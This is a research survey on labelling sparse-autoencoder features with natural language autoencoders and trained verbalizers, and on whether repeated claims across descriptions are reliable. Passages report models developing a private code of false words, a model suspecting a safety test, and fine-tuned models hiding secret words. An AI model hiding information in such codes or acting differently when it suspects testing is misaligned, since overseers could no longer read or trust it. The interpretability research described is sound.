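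| Score | How it works | Their verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nla_reconstructor | The reconstructor turns the label into an activation, and the score is its cosine similarity with the feature's vector | Works poorly |
| nla_verbalizer | The verbalizer describes the feature's vector, and the score is the similarity between the embeddings of that description and the label | Works okay |
| nla_verbalizer_last | The same, using only the description's last paragraph | Slightly better |

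Lin and Chanin suspect a conceptual error in the reconstructor score. One possible error is comparing the reconstructor's output with a feature's direction, because the reconstructor has learned to produce whole activations and a feature is only a small part of one. Suppose an activation has length one and the feature contributes a component of length 0.2, at right angles to everything else. Even a perfect reconstruction of that activation would have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the feature's direction. Subtracting the average activation first might help, since it would remove a large part that is unrelated to the label.

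The other two scores measure whether two labels agree. They would be circular for a label that came from the same verbalizer, and a low score doesn't show which label is wrong.

Another informal trial in 2026 tested whether one model's verbalizer could describe another model's features. The experimenter used 1,000 sentences to fit a linear map from layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B to layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. On held-out sentences, the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.868 with Gemma's own. They then mapped the decoder directions of 45 Qwen features into Gemma's activation space and had the Gemma verbalizer describe them. For comparison, Qwen's verbalizer described the original directions.

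All NLA descriptions sound somewhat alike, so the experimenter measured "lift", which is the similarity between a feature's Gemma and Qwen descriptions minus the average similarity between its Gemma description and the other features' Qwen descriptions. The average lift was 0.163, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.118 to 0.207. It rose to 0.209 when the experimenter mixed each direction with Gemma's average activation to make it more like a normal input. Without this step, the Gemma verbalizer often described the final token as "e.g." regardless of the feature.

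A high lift is easy to achieve here because the experimenter deliberately chose varied subjects, such as war, music, cooking and religion. A description has to be only roughly right to resemble its own feature more than the others. For example, after the mapping, the Gemma description of a feature labelled "food and recipes" on Neuronpedia was about preparing mushrooms. Someone with only that description would have had no reason to doubt that the feature was specifically about mushrooms.

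### Training a verbalizer on decoder directions

*SAEVerbalizer* trains a model for this task instead of relying on an NLA. The researchers add a decoder direction to Gemma 3's activations at the last four tokens of a fixed prompt ending with "The target concept is:". They scale the direction to 0.2 times the average length of the activations there. They then train the layers after this addition to complete the prompt with the feature's Neuronpedia label, and keep the earlier layers fixed.

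Because many Neuronpedia labels are poor, a language model first filters them. It checks whether a feature's strongest examples share a pattern, whether the label is specific, and whether it fits at least 87.5% of the examples. For each SAE, between 12,000 and 48,000 features pass the filter and go into training.

To test the verbalizer, another language model decides whether its label for a new feature agrees with Neuronpedia's. The best version uses layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma with 48,000 training pairs. There are three test sets, all of features whose labels passed a filter:

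| Test features | Untrained model | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the training filter | 1.6% | 52.3% |
| Passed a stricter filter, from the low-numbered part of the dictionary | 2.5% | 80.5% |
| Passed the stricter filter, from the whole dictionary | 1.2% | 56.1% |

The 80.5% comes from features that the SAE's training method prioritises, so it isn't representative of the dictionary. Most of the improvement needs little data. With 1,500 training pairs, the three figures were already 36.4%, 74.0% and 41.3%.

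Agreement mostly fell in later layers. With 12,000 training pairs, the results on the first test set were:

| Model | About 25% of the way through | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% | 18.7% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 24.5% |

This doesn't necessarily mean that later features are harder to describe. The method inserts each direction at the layer it came from, so few layers remain to turn a late-layer direction into words. The SAEs and their features also differ between columns.

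When the researchers inserted two directions at once, the verbalizer often combined them in one phrase. A feature for love and enthusiasm plus a feature for coffee gave "love of coffee", and exhaustion plus deadlines gave "deadlines and exhaustion". These are selected examples, but they illustrate a problem for methods like baez. If two features are active at the same position, a natural-sounding phrase in the description may not describe either one alone.

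### Agreement is not correctness

*SAEVerbalizer* acknowledges that the agreement figures are limited because Neuronpedia's labels are themselves guesses from activating examples. Suppose those labels are right for 80 of 100 features. A verbalizer that reproduced them all, including the 20 mistakes, would score 100%, while one that was right every time might score only about 80%.

Filtering raises the share of good references but doesn't remove this problem, because the filter also relies on the strongest activating examples. The "coff" feature in Llama 3.1 8B could pass the filter with the label "coffee" if its strongest examples all came from coffee shops. A verbalizer trained on such labels would learn to repeat the mistake and would score higher on the test for doing so.

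The judge is also lenient. It accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly and directly associated with it, so "preparing mushrooms" would probably count as a match for "food and recipes".

A verbalizer can also get decent agreement without interpreting a new direction. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels for its own features. A language model rated how similar each new label was to the reference, and the average was 76%. But copying the label of the most similar direction in the training set scored 58.5%, a much stronger baseline than an untrained model, which scored 40.1% even with the best of five constants.

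Still, a model trained on imperfect labels can produce better ones. Li and colleagues also tested the labels by simulation, and the reference labels scored 43.3 out of 100 while the trained model's labels scored 45.1. They attribute this small advantage to noise in the reference labels. Similarly, a regression line through noisy points can be closer to the truth than the points themselves.

Pepper and colleagues found a larger advantage with a much simpler method. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which in its simplest form multiplies the decoder direction by one number and adds a constant vector. To test a label, a model writes texts that fit it, and the hit rate is the share of those texts on which the feature is active at all. Each method had six attempts per feature. On Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

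| Source of the labels | Hit rate | Detection (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training label, repeated six times | 50.0% | 0.67 |
| Training label and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.70 |
| Simplest adapter | 66.8% | 0.76 |
| Larger adapter | 69.7% | 0.75 |

The paraphrases are the fairer comparison because they give the training labels some variety too. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the best adapter only matched the training labels on detection, where both had an F1 of 0.72.

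The event listener feature shows that agreement with the training label can be misleading. Its training label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which it shared with 50 other features, and texts written to fit that label activated the feature only 2% of the time. The adapter's labels mentioned event listeners, event handlers and callback functions, and had hit rates of 98% to 100%. A test that treated the training label as the right answer could have marked all the adapter's labels wrong. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example, and such extreme cases are uncommon. In one SAE for the 8B model, 30 of 4,541 features had a hit rate of zero for every version of the training label but a perfect score for some adapter label.

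However, the adapter does more than translate the direction into words. The added vector, which is the same for every feature, accounted for about 85% of the improvement in validation loss, a measure of how well the adapter predicts labels it didn't train on. With no feature as input, the adapter still produces generic descriptions in the style of the training labels.

### Rewarding labels that activate the feature

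If agreement is a poor target, researchers can instead train on the feature's behaviour. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels, as in *SAEVerbalizer*. This model then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features. Another language model writes four texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers measure the feature's highest activation on them. They train the labelling model to prefer the candidate whose texts produced the highest activation over a weaker candidate, then repeat the process with the improved model.

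They tested the result on 300 new features per layer. "Generative accuracy" is the share of ten new texts that activate the feature to more than half of its recorded maximum. The input score is the share of features that are more active on texts written to fit the label than on neutral texts. For the output score, a judge reads text from three steered models and picks the one that matches the label, so guessing would score 33%. These are the results for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B:

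| Source of the labels | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia's default, by GPT-4o mini | 33.9% | 49.0% | 69.3% |
| Activating examples, by GPT-5 | 54.5% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Activating examples, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 71.7% |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

Labels from generated descriptions are far better than the labels the verbalizer was trained on. But most of the difference in generative accuracy disappears when a stronger model writes labels from the activating examples. So a verbalizer that surpasses its training labels may only match what a better explainer could have written from the same examples.

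Generative accuracy is also close to what the training rewards. The first round of preference training raised it by 26 percentage points, compared with 20 for the input score and 5 for the output score. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy kept rising while the output score fell. They suggest that selecting for high activation narrows the labels.

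A narrow label can do very well on this kind of test. GPT-5 labelled one Llama feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", and a text written to fit that label didn't activate it. SAEExplainer labelled the same feature as film titles containing "Hates", and a text with three such titles reached an activation of 12.4, about four times the recorded maximum. This is good evidence that "Hates" matters, but not that film titles do, because texts written to fit the label can't show whether the feature also responds to "Hates" elsewhere.

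SAEExplainer's performance also varies with depth, but differently from *SAEVerbalizer*'s. On Gemma 2 9B, its input score dipped halfway through the network, then recovered and stayed above 80% in the later layers. SAEExplainer inserts every direction near the start of the network, so nearly all the layers can help describe even a late feature. This supports the idea that the decline in *SAEVerbalizer* comes partly from where it inserts the direction.

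The output score, by contrast, kept falling in the later layers and was lowest 90% of the way through the model. It was even lower for layer 22 of the larger Gemma 2 27B, where SAEExplainer's labels scored 38.3% and GPT-5's scored 40.0%. The test used 300 features, and guessing would be right one time in three, so neither kind of label helped the judge much to recognise what a feature does to the model's output.

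## Does repetition across descriptions make a claim more likely to be true?

Every method of reducing many descriptions to one label assumes that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in many of them. Repetition is decent evidence about the general subject of a text and weaker evidence about details, but it doesn't help detect a mistake that the verbalizer makes every time.

### Independent errors and shared errors

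Suppose a feature is active on text about coffee, and a verbalizer describes 50 of the positions where it is active. Each description has a 40% chance of naming coffee, and otherwise names one of 30 wrong subjects at random. Most descriptions are wrong, but coffee appears in about 20 and each wrong subject in about one. Counting gives the right label because the errors are independent and spread across many subjects.

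Now suppose that all the wrong descriptions name restaurants. Restaurants then appear in about 30 descriptions and coffee in about 20, so the count gives the wrong label. More descriptions only make the mistake look more convincing, since 500 would give about 300 for restaurants and 200 for coffee.

Real errors probably fall between these extremes. Take one false claim, and let $r$ be the correlation between its appearance in one description and its appearance in another. If the variance for a single description is $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average over $n$ descriptions is

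$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

With independent errors, $r$ is zero and the variance is just $\sigma^2/n$. So $n$ correlated descriptions are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation $r$ | Value of 50 descriptions | Value of 200 | Limit for any number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 200 | none |
| 0.01 | 34 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
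| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With $r = 0.3$, 50 descriptions are worth about three independent ones, and another 150 add almost nothing.

For example, suppose a verbalizer wrongly mentions recipes in 10% of its descriptions, averaged over many features. The expected count in a set of 50 descriptions is five. With independent errors, the standard deviation is 2.1, so a count of 20 would almost certainly mean the feature is related to recipes. With $r = 0.3$, the standard deviation is 8.4, and a count of 20 could easily occur by chance.

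Nobody seems to have measured $r$ for generated descriptions, so 0.3 is only an illustration. But small values matter too. In the earlier invented example, with 200 active descriptions and 200 controls, the word "market" had a standardised score of 5.7. That would fall to 3.3 with $r = 0.01$ within each set, and to 0.7 with $r = 0.3$. (The controls cancel only those mistakes that are equally common in both sets.)

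$r$ should depend on where the descriptions come from. Two descriptions of the same activation differ only because the verbalizer samples its words at random. Descriptions of neighbouring tokens come from different activations but the same text. Descriptions from unrelated documents have the least in common, although they still share a verbalizer and anything that regularly accompanies the feature. A feature's label should be based on descriptions from unrelated documents, but most of the evidence comes from descriptions of the same activation or of neighbouring tokens.

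### Do recurring claims turn out to be true?

The main evidence that repeated claims are more likely to be true comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text in a sample. A smaller Claude model extracted the checkable claims from the descriptions and judged whether the text supported them. The researchers then counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more often true, so errors at neighbouring tokens must be at least partly independent.

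They also found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. According to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the text supported 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details.

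Recurring claims may be more reliable partly because more of them concern themes, which are easier to repeat than quotations. If so, recurrence would be less useful for choosing between two equally specific labels, such as "espresso" and "lattes".

Researchers who require repetition can also dismiss true claims, because a claim that is true at only a few positions will look unreliable. In one safety test, Claude wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of even the tokens next to that passage didn't mention the suspicion.

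In a separate experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor to check claims by deleting them one at a time from a description and measuring how much the reconstruction error increased. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both trends were noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak test of any one claim. Averaging its results over many descriptions might help, but only if its mistakes are also independent.

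Some evidence suggests that descriptions of different positions mostly repeat the same information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.7 million descriptions of text involving concealment or prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input). On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the positions was nearly as likely to produce a description of the threat as describing all of them. But finding a threat takes only one good description, so the result is little help in judging how many are needed to establish that a claim is true.

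### Descriptions can be useful when most of their claims are false

Most claims in the open models' descriptions are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four released NLAs. A language model split each description into separate assertions and compared them with the source text. "Assertion risk" is the share of assertions that the text contradicts or doesn't support, and "token coverage" is the share of the description's tokens that these contradicted or unsupported assertions occupy. For example, if a 100-token description makes eight assertions and the text supports two, the assertion risk is 75%. If the other six take up 60 tokens, the token coverage is 60%.

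Neither measure covers predictions about later text or claims about the model's hidden computation, because the source text can't settle them.

To measure usefulness, the researchers gave a language model only the description. The model answered questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense, and tried to pick the text's real continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Assertion risk | Token coverage | Correct about the text | Correct continuation |
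| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

One of their examples helps explain how the same descriptions can do so badly on the first two measures and so well on the others. The source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name, but it gave the wrong names (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell). A reader could still easily recognise the right continuation.

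Aggregation handles this kind of error well. The three names differ, but "real name" would probably recur, so counting repetitions would keep the correct part and drop the rest. A label usually needs only the subject, so assertion risk is a stricter standard than labelling requires.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an even more extreme example, in which fewer than 1% of the claims from the NLA with the false warm start were plausible at the end of training. For a passage about strength training, this NLA wrongly described a book but still mentioned exercise several times. A word count over such descriptions might well produce "exercise".

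The high assertion risk therefore doesn't mean that 75% or more of the labels would be wrong. It also doesn't show that aggregation is safe, because Lek and colleagues didn't measure how often two descriptions make the same false claim. A verbalizer with an assertion risk of 90% could give better labels than one with a risk of 30% if its errors differed from one description to the next and the other's were repeated.

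### Does more training help?

Repetition across descriptions does not reliably make a claim more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, assertion risk rose by up to 11 percentage points from the warm start. In the normally trained NLA from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. The results may disagree because the models differ in size or because some judges scored the claims more strictly.

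Lek and colleagues also report that reconstruction quality correlates strongly with an index combining assertion risk and writing defects, at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, another open model. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both quantities tend to rise during training and would correlate even if neither affected the other.

As their claims became less reliable, the descriptions became more informative about particular texts. To test their usefulness more strictly, the researchers paired similar texts that gave different answers to one question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. With no description, a judge had a 50% chance of choosing the right answer. With a description from the warm-started NLA, the typical probability it gave to the right answer was 60–67%, depending on the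 model. Later in training, it was 68–82%.

One plausible reason is that a false detail can still contain useful information. For a text about a Korean court, the wrong king's name gives the reconstructor more information than "East Asian history" would, and in fewer words. The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so the wrong name can score higher.

Training an NLA for longer doesn't necessarily make it more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that all its measures improved early in training, but that long training could harm performance on some tests of whether an NLA reveals hidden knowledge or deception.

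### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues tried to improve the descriptions by changing the reward. Ordinary training asks the reconstructor for a single activation, and its best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. If $\mu(z)$ is that average for description $z$, and all activations and guesses have length one, the lowest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

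Any information that leaves the average unchanged therefore earns no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "horizontal" gives real information by ruling out north and south. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the lowest expected error is 2 with or without the description.

In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out north. The verbalizer's reward sums the reconstructor's performance across many noise levels. Very little noise would make the description unnecessary, and pure noise would bring back the original problem, so most of the useful signal comes from levels in between.

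| Target model | Assertion risk, ordinary training | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Correct about the text, ordinary training | Correct about the text, Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is a substantial improvement with little loss of usefulness, but most assertions are still false. The theory shows that Flow-NLA can reward more kinds of information, but not that the information has to be true, so it doesn't explain why false claims should decrease. The researchers acknowledge that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording. Other teams have trained verbalizers for factual accuracy more directly.

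### Changing one claim at a time

If a false claim makes the reconstruction worse, training has a reason to remove it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how often this happens with a claim-flip test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B:

1. Reconstruct the activation from the original description and score the result.
2. Change one specific claim to a false alternative, such as one king's name to another's, and leave everything else alone.
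3. Reconstruct and score again. If the score falls by more than a threshold, the reconstruction depended on the claim, and Dingeto calls the claim "grounded".

The score is a rescaled cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - f}{1 - f}$$

where $f$ is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other texts. A score of 0 is no better than a random pairing, and 1 is perfect.

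The original descriptions scored 0.84 on average, so the NLA was working well. But of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and only 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02. The edits had to be small for the test to work. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded.

The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where a topic was definitely present in the activation, a similar procedure recovered it only 28% of the time.

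Redundancy may also explain part of the low figure. Hiding all the content words in a description removed 96% of its score, while paraphrasing the description removed only 11%. So the words matter a great deal together, even though almost no single claim matters alone. If a description mentions espresso, baristas and cappuccino, changing one of them still leaves the reconstructor enough information. An ungrounded claim may still be true, but training doesn't correct it if it is false.

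Many of the described details may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recover information about the text from activations at single positions. Chance-corrected accuracy was about 18% for the general subject and 6% for specific facts. Averaging the activations over many positions raised accuracy for the general subject to about 50%. This is good evidence that pooling positions helps to identify a theme, although Dingeto pooled activations rather than descriptions.

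These probes miss anything the activation stores in a more complicated form. Still, a verbalizer that has to write a specific description must guess any details the activation lacks.

Resampling descriptions doesn't remove most of the false claims. Dingeto generated five descriptions of the same activation and had a judge choose the most truthful, but the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. This test picked one description rather than counting what the five had in common, but it shows that most of the alternatives were about as inaccurate.

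### False words that work as a code

A consistent false claim is much worse for aggregation than a random one. Dingeto found that NLAs can learn to make consistent false claims in an artificial setting, where small language models were trained on stories from a fixed template. Each story had a character, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so the correct description was always known.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. Changing either false detail made the reconstruction worse. The verbalizer and reconstructor seem to have learned a private code, in which a false word carries information about the activation. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

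Dingeto confirmed this by swapping in an independent reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's descriptions. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor were just weaker in general, true claims should have lost their effect too, so the false words probably had a special meaning only for the verbalizer and its original reconstructor.

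If a verbalizer wrote "mirror" whenever a text mentioned a compass, a compass feature would get the label "mirror". Generating more descriptions would increase the number that contain "mirror". Comparing them with control descriptions would make the label seem even better supported, because "mirror" would be rare in descriptions of texts without a compass.

Nobody has shown that the released NLAs have codes like this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one in their paraphrasing and translation tests, but those tests detect codes that depend on exact wording. A paraphrase of "carrying a mirror" still mentions a mirror, so a code based on false meanings could go undetected. An independent reconstructor is a better test for that kind of code.

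### What the verbalizer already knows

A verbalizer may also use its own knowledge of the world to fill gaps. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods of describing activations in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* LIT trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no special training.

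The researchers invented a set of people and trained a target model on their biographies. They then asked a verbalizer, which hadn't seen the biographies, about each person's country, favourite food and other attributes. There were three versions of the data:

| Invented people | LIT's accuracy on country |
| --- | --- |
| Attributes match what the name suggests | 72% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 3% |
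| Invented names and invented attributes | 0% |

The verbalizer seems to have inferred the country from the name. If it had been reading what the target had learned, shuffling should have made little difference, because the target learned the shuffled facts too. Instead, its answers for the shuffled people matched their original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

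The reverse experiment supports this. The researchers trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the invented facts, and LIT's accuracy was still between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer could only have learned the facts from its own training.

Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so the two begin with the same knowledge, but the verbalizer can still guess at details missing from the activation. Suppose a feature is active on passages about people with Italian surnames, most of whom live in Argentina. If the activation contains the surname but not the country, the verbalizer may repeatedly write "Italy". The controls wouldn't reveal the error, because "Italy" would in fact be more common in the descriptions of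 the active set.

Using a second verbalizer might remove a shared habit, but describing more documents won't. With $r = 0.3$, 50 descriptions from one verbalizer are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones. If 25 come from each of two verbalizers whose errors are unrelated, they are equivalent to 6.1. In practice the errors would probably be related, especially if both verbalizers learned from summaries by the same model. If the correlation between verbalizers were 0.15, the 50 descriptions would be equivalent to 4.2. That gain is small, but readers could also see which claims appear in only one verbalizer's descriptions.

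### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A claim that recurs across verbalizers and helps the reconstruction may still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld divide a description into a part that identifies an activation and a part that explains its role. Their example describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

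If the second part does affect the reconstruction, its reward depends on how close it brings the result to the original activation, not on whether it is true. Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiment the same way. False claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score measures closeness. All the claims in that experiment were about the input text, so it didn't test explanations of what the model was doing.

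The best reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on the reconstruction score alone. They also found that changing an explanatory word can change the model's behaviour in the expected way. In one experiment, they asked Claude for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered Claude with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The words about reward therefore corresponded to something that affected Claude's choice.

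Šekrst and Geld accept the result but argue that the evidence comes from the steering, because a false explanation that pointed to the same region of activation space would have had just as high a reconstruction score. This seems right, and it suggests treating explanations as guesses and testing a sample of them by steering.

For feature labels, the objection matters most when the label describes the model's behaviour. A label like "apologies" describes only the inputs, so repeated mentions of apologies are relevant evidence, provided they aren't a shared error. "Deciding to soften bad news" is a much stronger claim, because it is about what the model is doing. A verbalizer could write that phrase in all 200 descriptions simply because it is a natural thing to say about apologies, and the count would then be no evidence that the model is deciding anything.

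## Does the label describe the feature, or only the texts in which it is active?

The label could be wrong even if every description were accurate. A verbalizer describes a whole activation, so 200 accurate descriptions may all give the same topic or genre for the texts where a feature is active without identifying what activates it. The label "e-commerce" for the Redbubble feature may be an example. Better comparisons can reduce this problem, but they only concern the feature's inputs, so finding out what the feature does in the model takes a different kind of evidence.

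### When a topic accompanies the feature

Suppose a feature is active on measurements, such as "200 g" or "two cups". Measurements are common in recipes, so 80% of the positions where the feature is active come from recipes. "Recipe" appears in 90% of the verbalizer's descriptions of those positions, and therefore in 72% of all the active descriptions. A measurement appears in only 40% of them.

Random controls make this worse. If 2% of ordinary text is recipes, "recipe" appears in about 2% of the controls, and "measurement" might appear in 1%. With 200 descriptions in each set, the standardised log-odds are 9.4 for "recipe" and 6.1 for "measurement". The wrong label therefore scores higher, even though every description that mentions a recipe is correct.

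NLAs are especially prone to this because their descriptions usually start by stating what kind of document the text is. But it also happens with labels based on activating examples. He and colleagues describe a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all, but texts written to fit a narrower label, which named the Dart programming language and some of its objects, activated it strongly.

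The risk is lower for a feature that is active across many topics. *SAEVerbalizer* gives the example of a feature that responds to "gu" at the start of a word, as in "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume". Texts containing these words have no topic in common, so a count of topics would probably find nothing, which is better than a false result.

### Matching the controls

If 80% of the controls for the measurement feature also come from recipes, "recipe" appears in 72% of both sets and its score drops to zero. "Measurement" might now appear in 5% of the controls, but it would still score 7.2.

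The trouble is that this also removes "recipe" when it is the right label. It is safer to vary the topic and the token separately and record where the feature is active:

| Position | A measurement feature | A recipe feature | A feature for measurements in recipes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement in a recipe | Active | Active | Active |
| Other word in a recipe | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
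| Measurement in a physics textbook | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Other word in a physics textbook | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

This test needs only activations, but the descriptions still help suggest which properties to vary. Without some idea of what the feature might be, a researcher would have little reason to compare recipes with physics textbooks.

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses contrasting texts to decide which features belong to a subject. It first keeps features that are common in the target texts, more characteristic of them than of other texts, or concentrated in particular chapters. For each feature, it then collects the proposed description and passages from both the target and contrasting texts. A review step checks whether the concept is visible in the target passages, whether it belongs to the subject or is incidental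 background, and whether it is distinctive. The second check addresses the recipe problem directly, but it relies on a judgement about the passages, not a new measurement of the feature.

### Sampling across activation strengths

Another check compares descriptions from positions where the feature is weakly, moderately and strongly active, since the verbalizer gains more by mentioning a strong feature. For example, "measurement" might appear in 15% of descriptions where the feature is weakest and 65% where it is strongest, while "recipe" stays near 72% throughout. The rise would be evidence that "measurement" describes the feature, unless another feature also gets stronger at those positions. There seems to be no published test of this on NLA descriptions.

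Activation strength also matters when testing outputs, because steering may have different effects depending on whether the feature is already active. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) therefore measures the effects of steering 300 features per model on a mix of texts that activate the feature most, random texts, and texts where it is weak or inactive.

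### Describing the difference between two activations

Instead of comparing two sets of descriptions, one can subtract the activations first and describe the result. If $h_a$ comes from a position where feature $i$ is active and $h_c$ from a matched control, then roughly

$$h_a - h_c = f_i d_i + e$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's strength, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $e$ is whatever else differs between the two positions. A shared topic mostly cancels out.

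The leftover $e$ can still be a problem. The verbalizer receives every vector at a fixed length, so a small difference is scaled up, which enlarges the leftover along with the feature's part. For example, if the feature's part has length 0.2 and $e$ has length 0.3 at right angles to it, the difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with the feature's direction. Averaging the differences from 25 pairs with unrelated leftovers would raise that to about 0.96.

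The best control would be the same activation with only the feature removed. Then $e$ is zero and the difference points exactly along the decoder direction, so this method becomes the one *SAEVerbalizer* uses.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the released NLAs can describe such vectors. These NLAs, for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, were trained only on whole activations.

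The first test used word analogies. Taking the activation for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" should give something like "queen". The test used 30,176 such combinations, built from 573 word pairs, with four descriptions sampled for each. At the word's own position, 80–87% of the descriptions named the target word, depending on the model. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. They could have, since *SAEVerbalizer* found that reversing a feature's direction tends to give a related subject, with "lessons learned" becoming "lesson plan".

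The verbalizer might have named the target by association, because a description of "Baghdad" could mention Iraq without any arithmetic. The researchers therefore kept only analogies where descriptions of the added word alone never named the target. Descriptions of the combined vector still named it 77–82% of the time, which is good evidence that the NLAs can describe sums and differences of activations, at least for isolated words.

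The next test was closer to labelling something unknown. For each of the four models, the researchers took 20 fine-tuned versions, each trained to hide a different secret word. They ran each fine-tuned version and its original on the same 20 neutral prompts, subtracted the activations token by token, and described the differences. For most fine-tuned versions, some descriptions named the secret word. They named it most often at positions before the user's prompt, in the system prompt and the markers that structure a chat, so a description could name the word before the model had generated anything. At positions inside the user's prompt, the chance that at least one of four descriptions named the word was mostly below 30%.

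Controls were still needed after subtraction because the NLAs often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whatever the secret word was. The versions whose secret words were "book" and "song" therefore looked like successes for a reason unrelated to their training.

Genre and format were a problem too. The researchers also tested three versions of Qwen trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports. A language model agent used the evidence from each method to work out what the training had been about, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

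| Evidence given to the agent | Average grade |
| --- | --- |
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler ways of reading the same differences | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA descriptions | 2.67 |
| No access to activations, only questions to the models | 1.80 |

The NLA descriptions typically opened with a phrase about format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the financial advice only briefly. Nearly all the descriptions mentioned the format, but only some mentioned financial advice, so the agent took the format to be the main finding.

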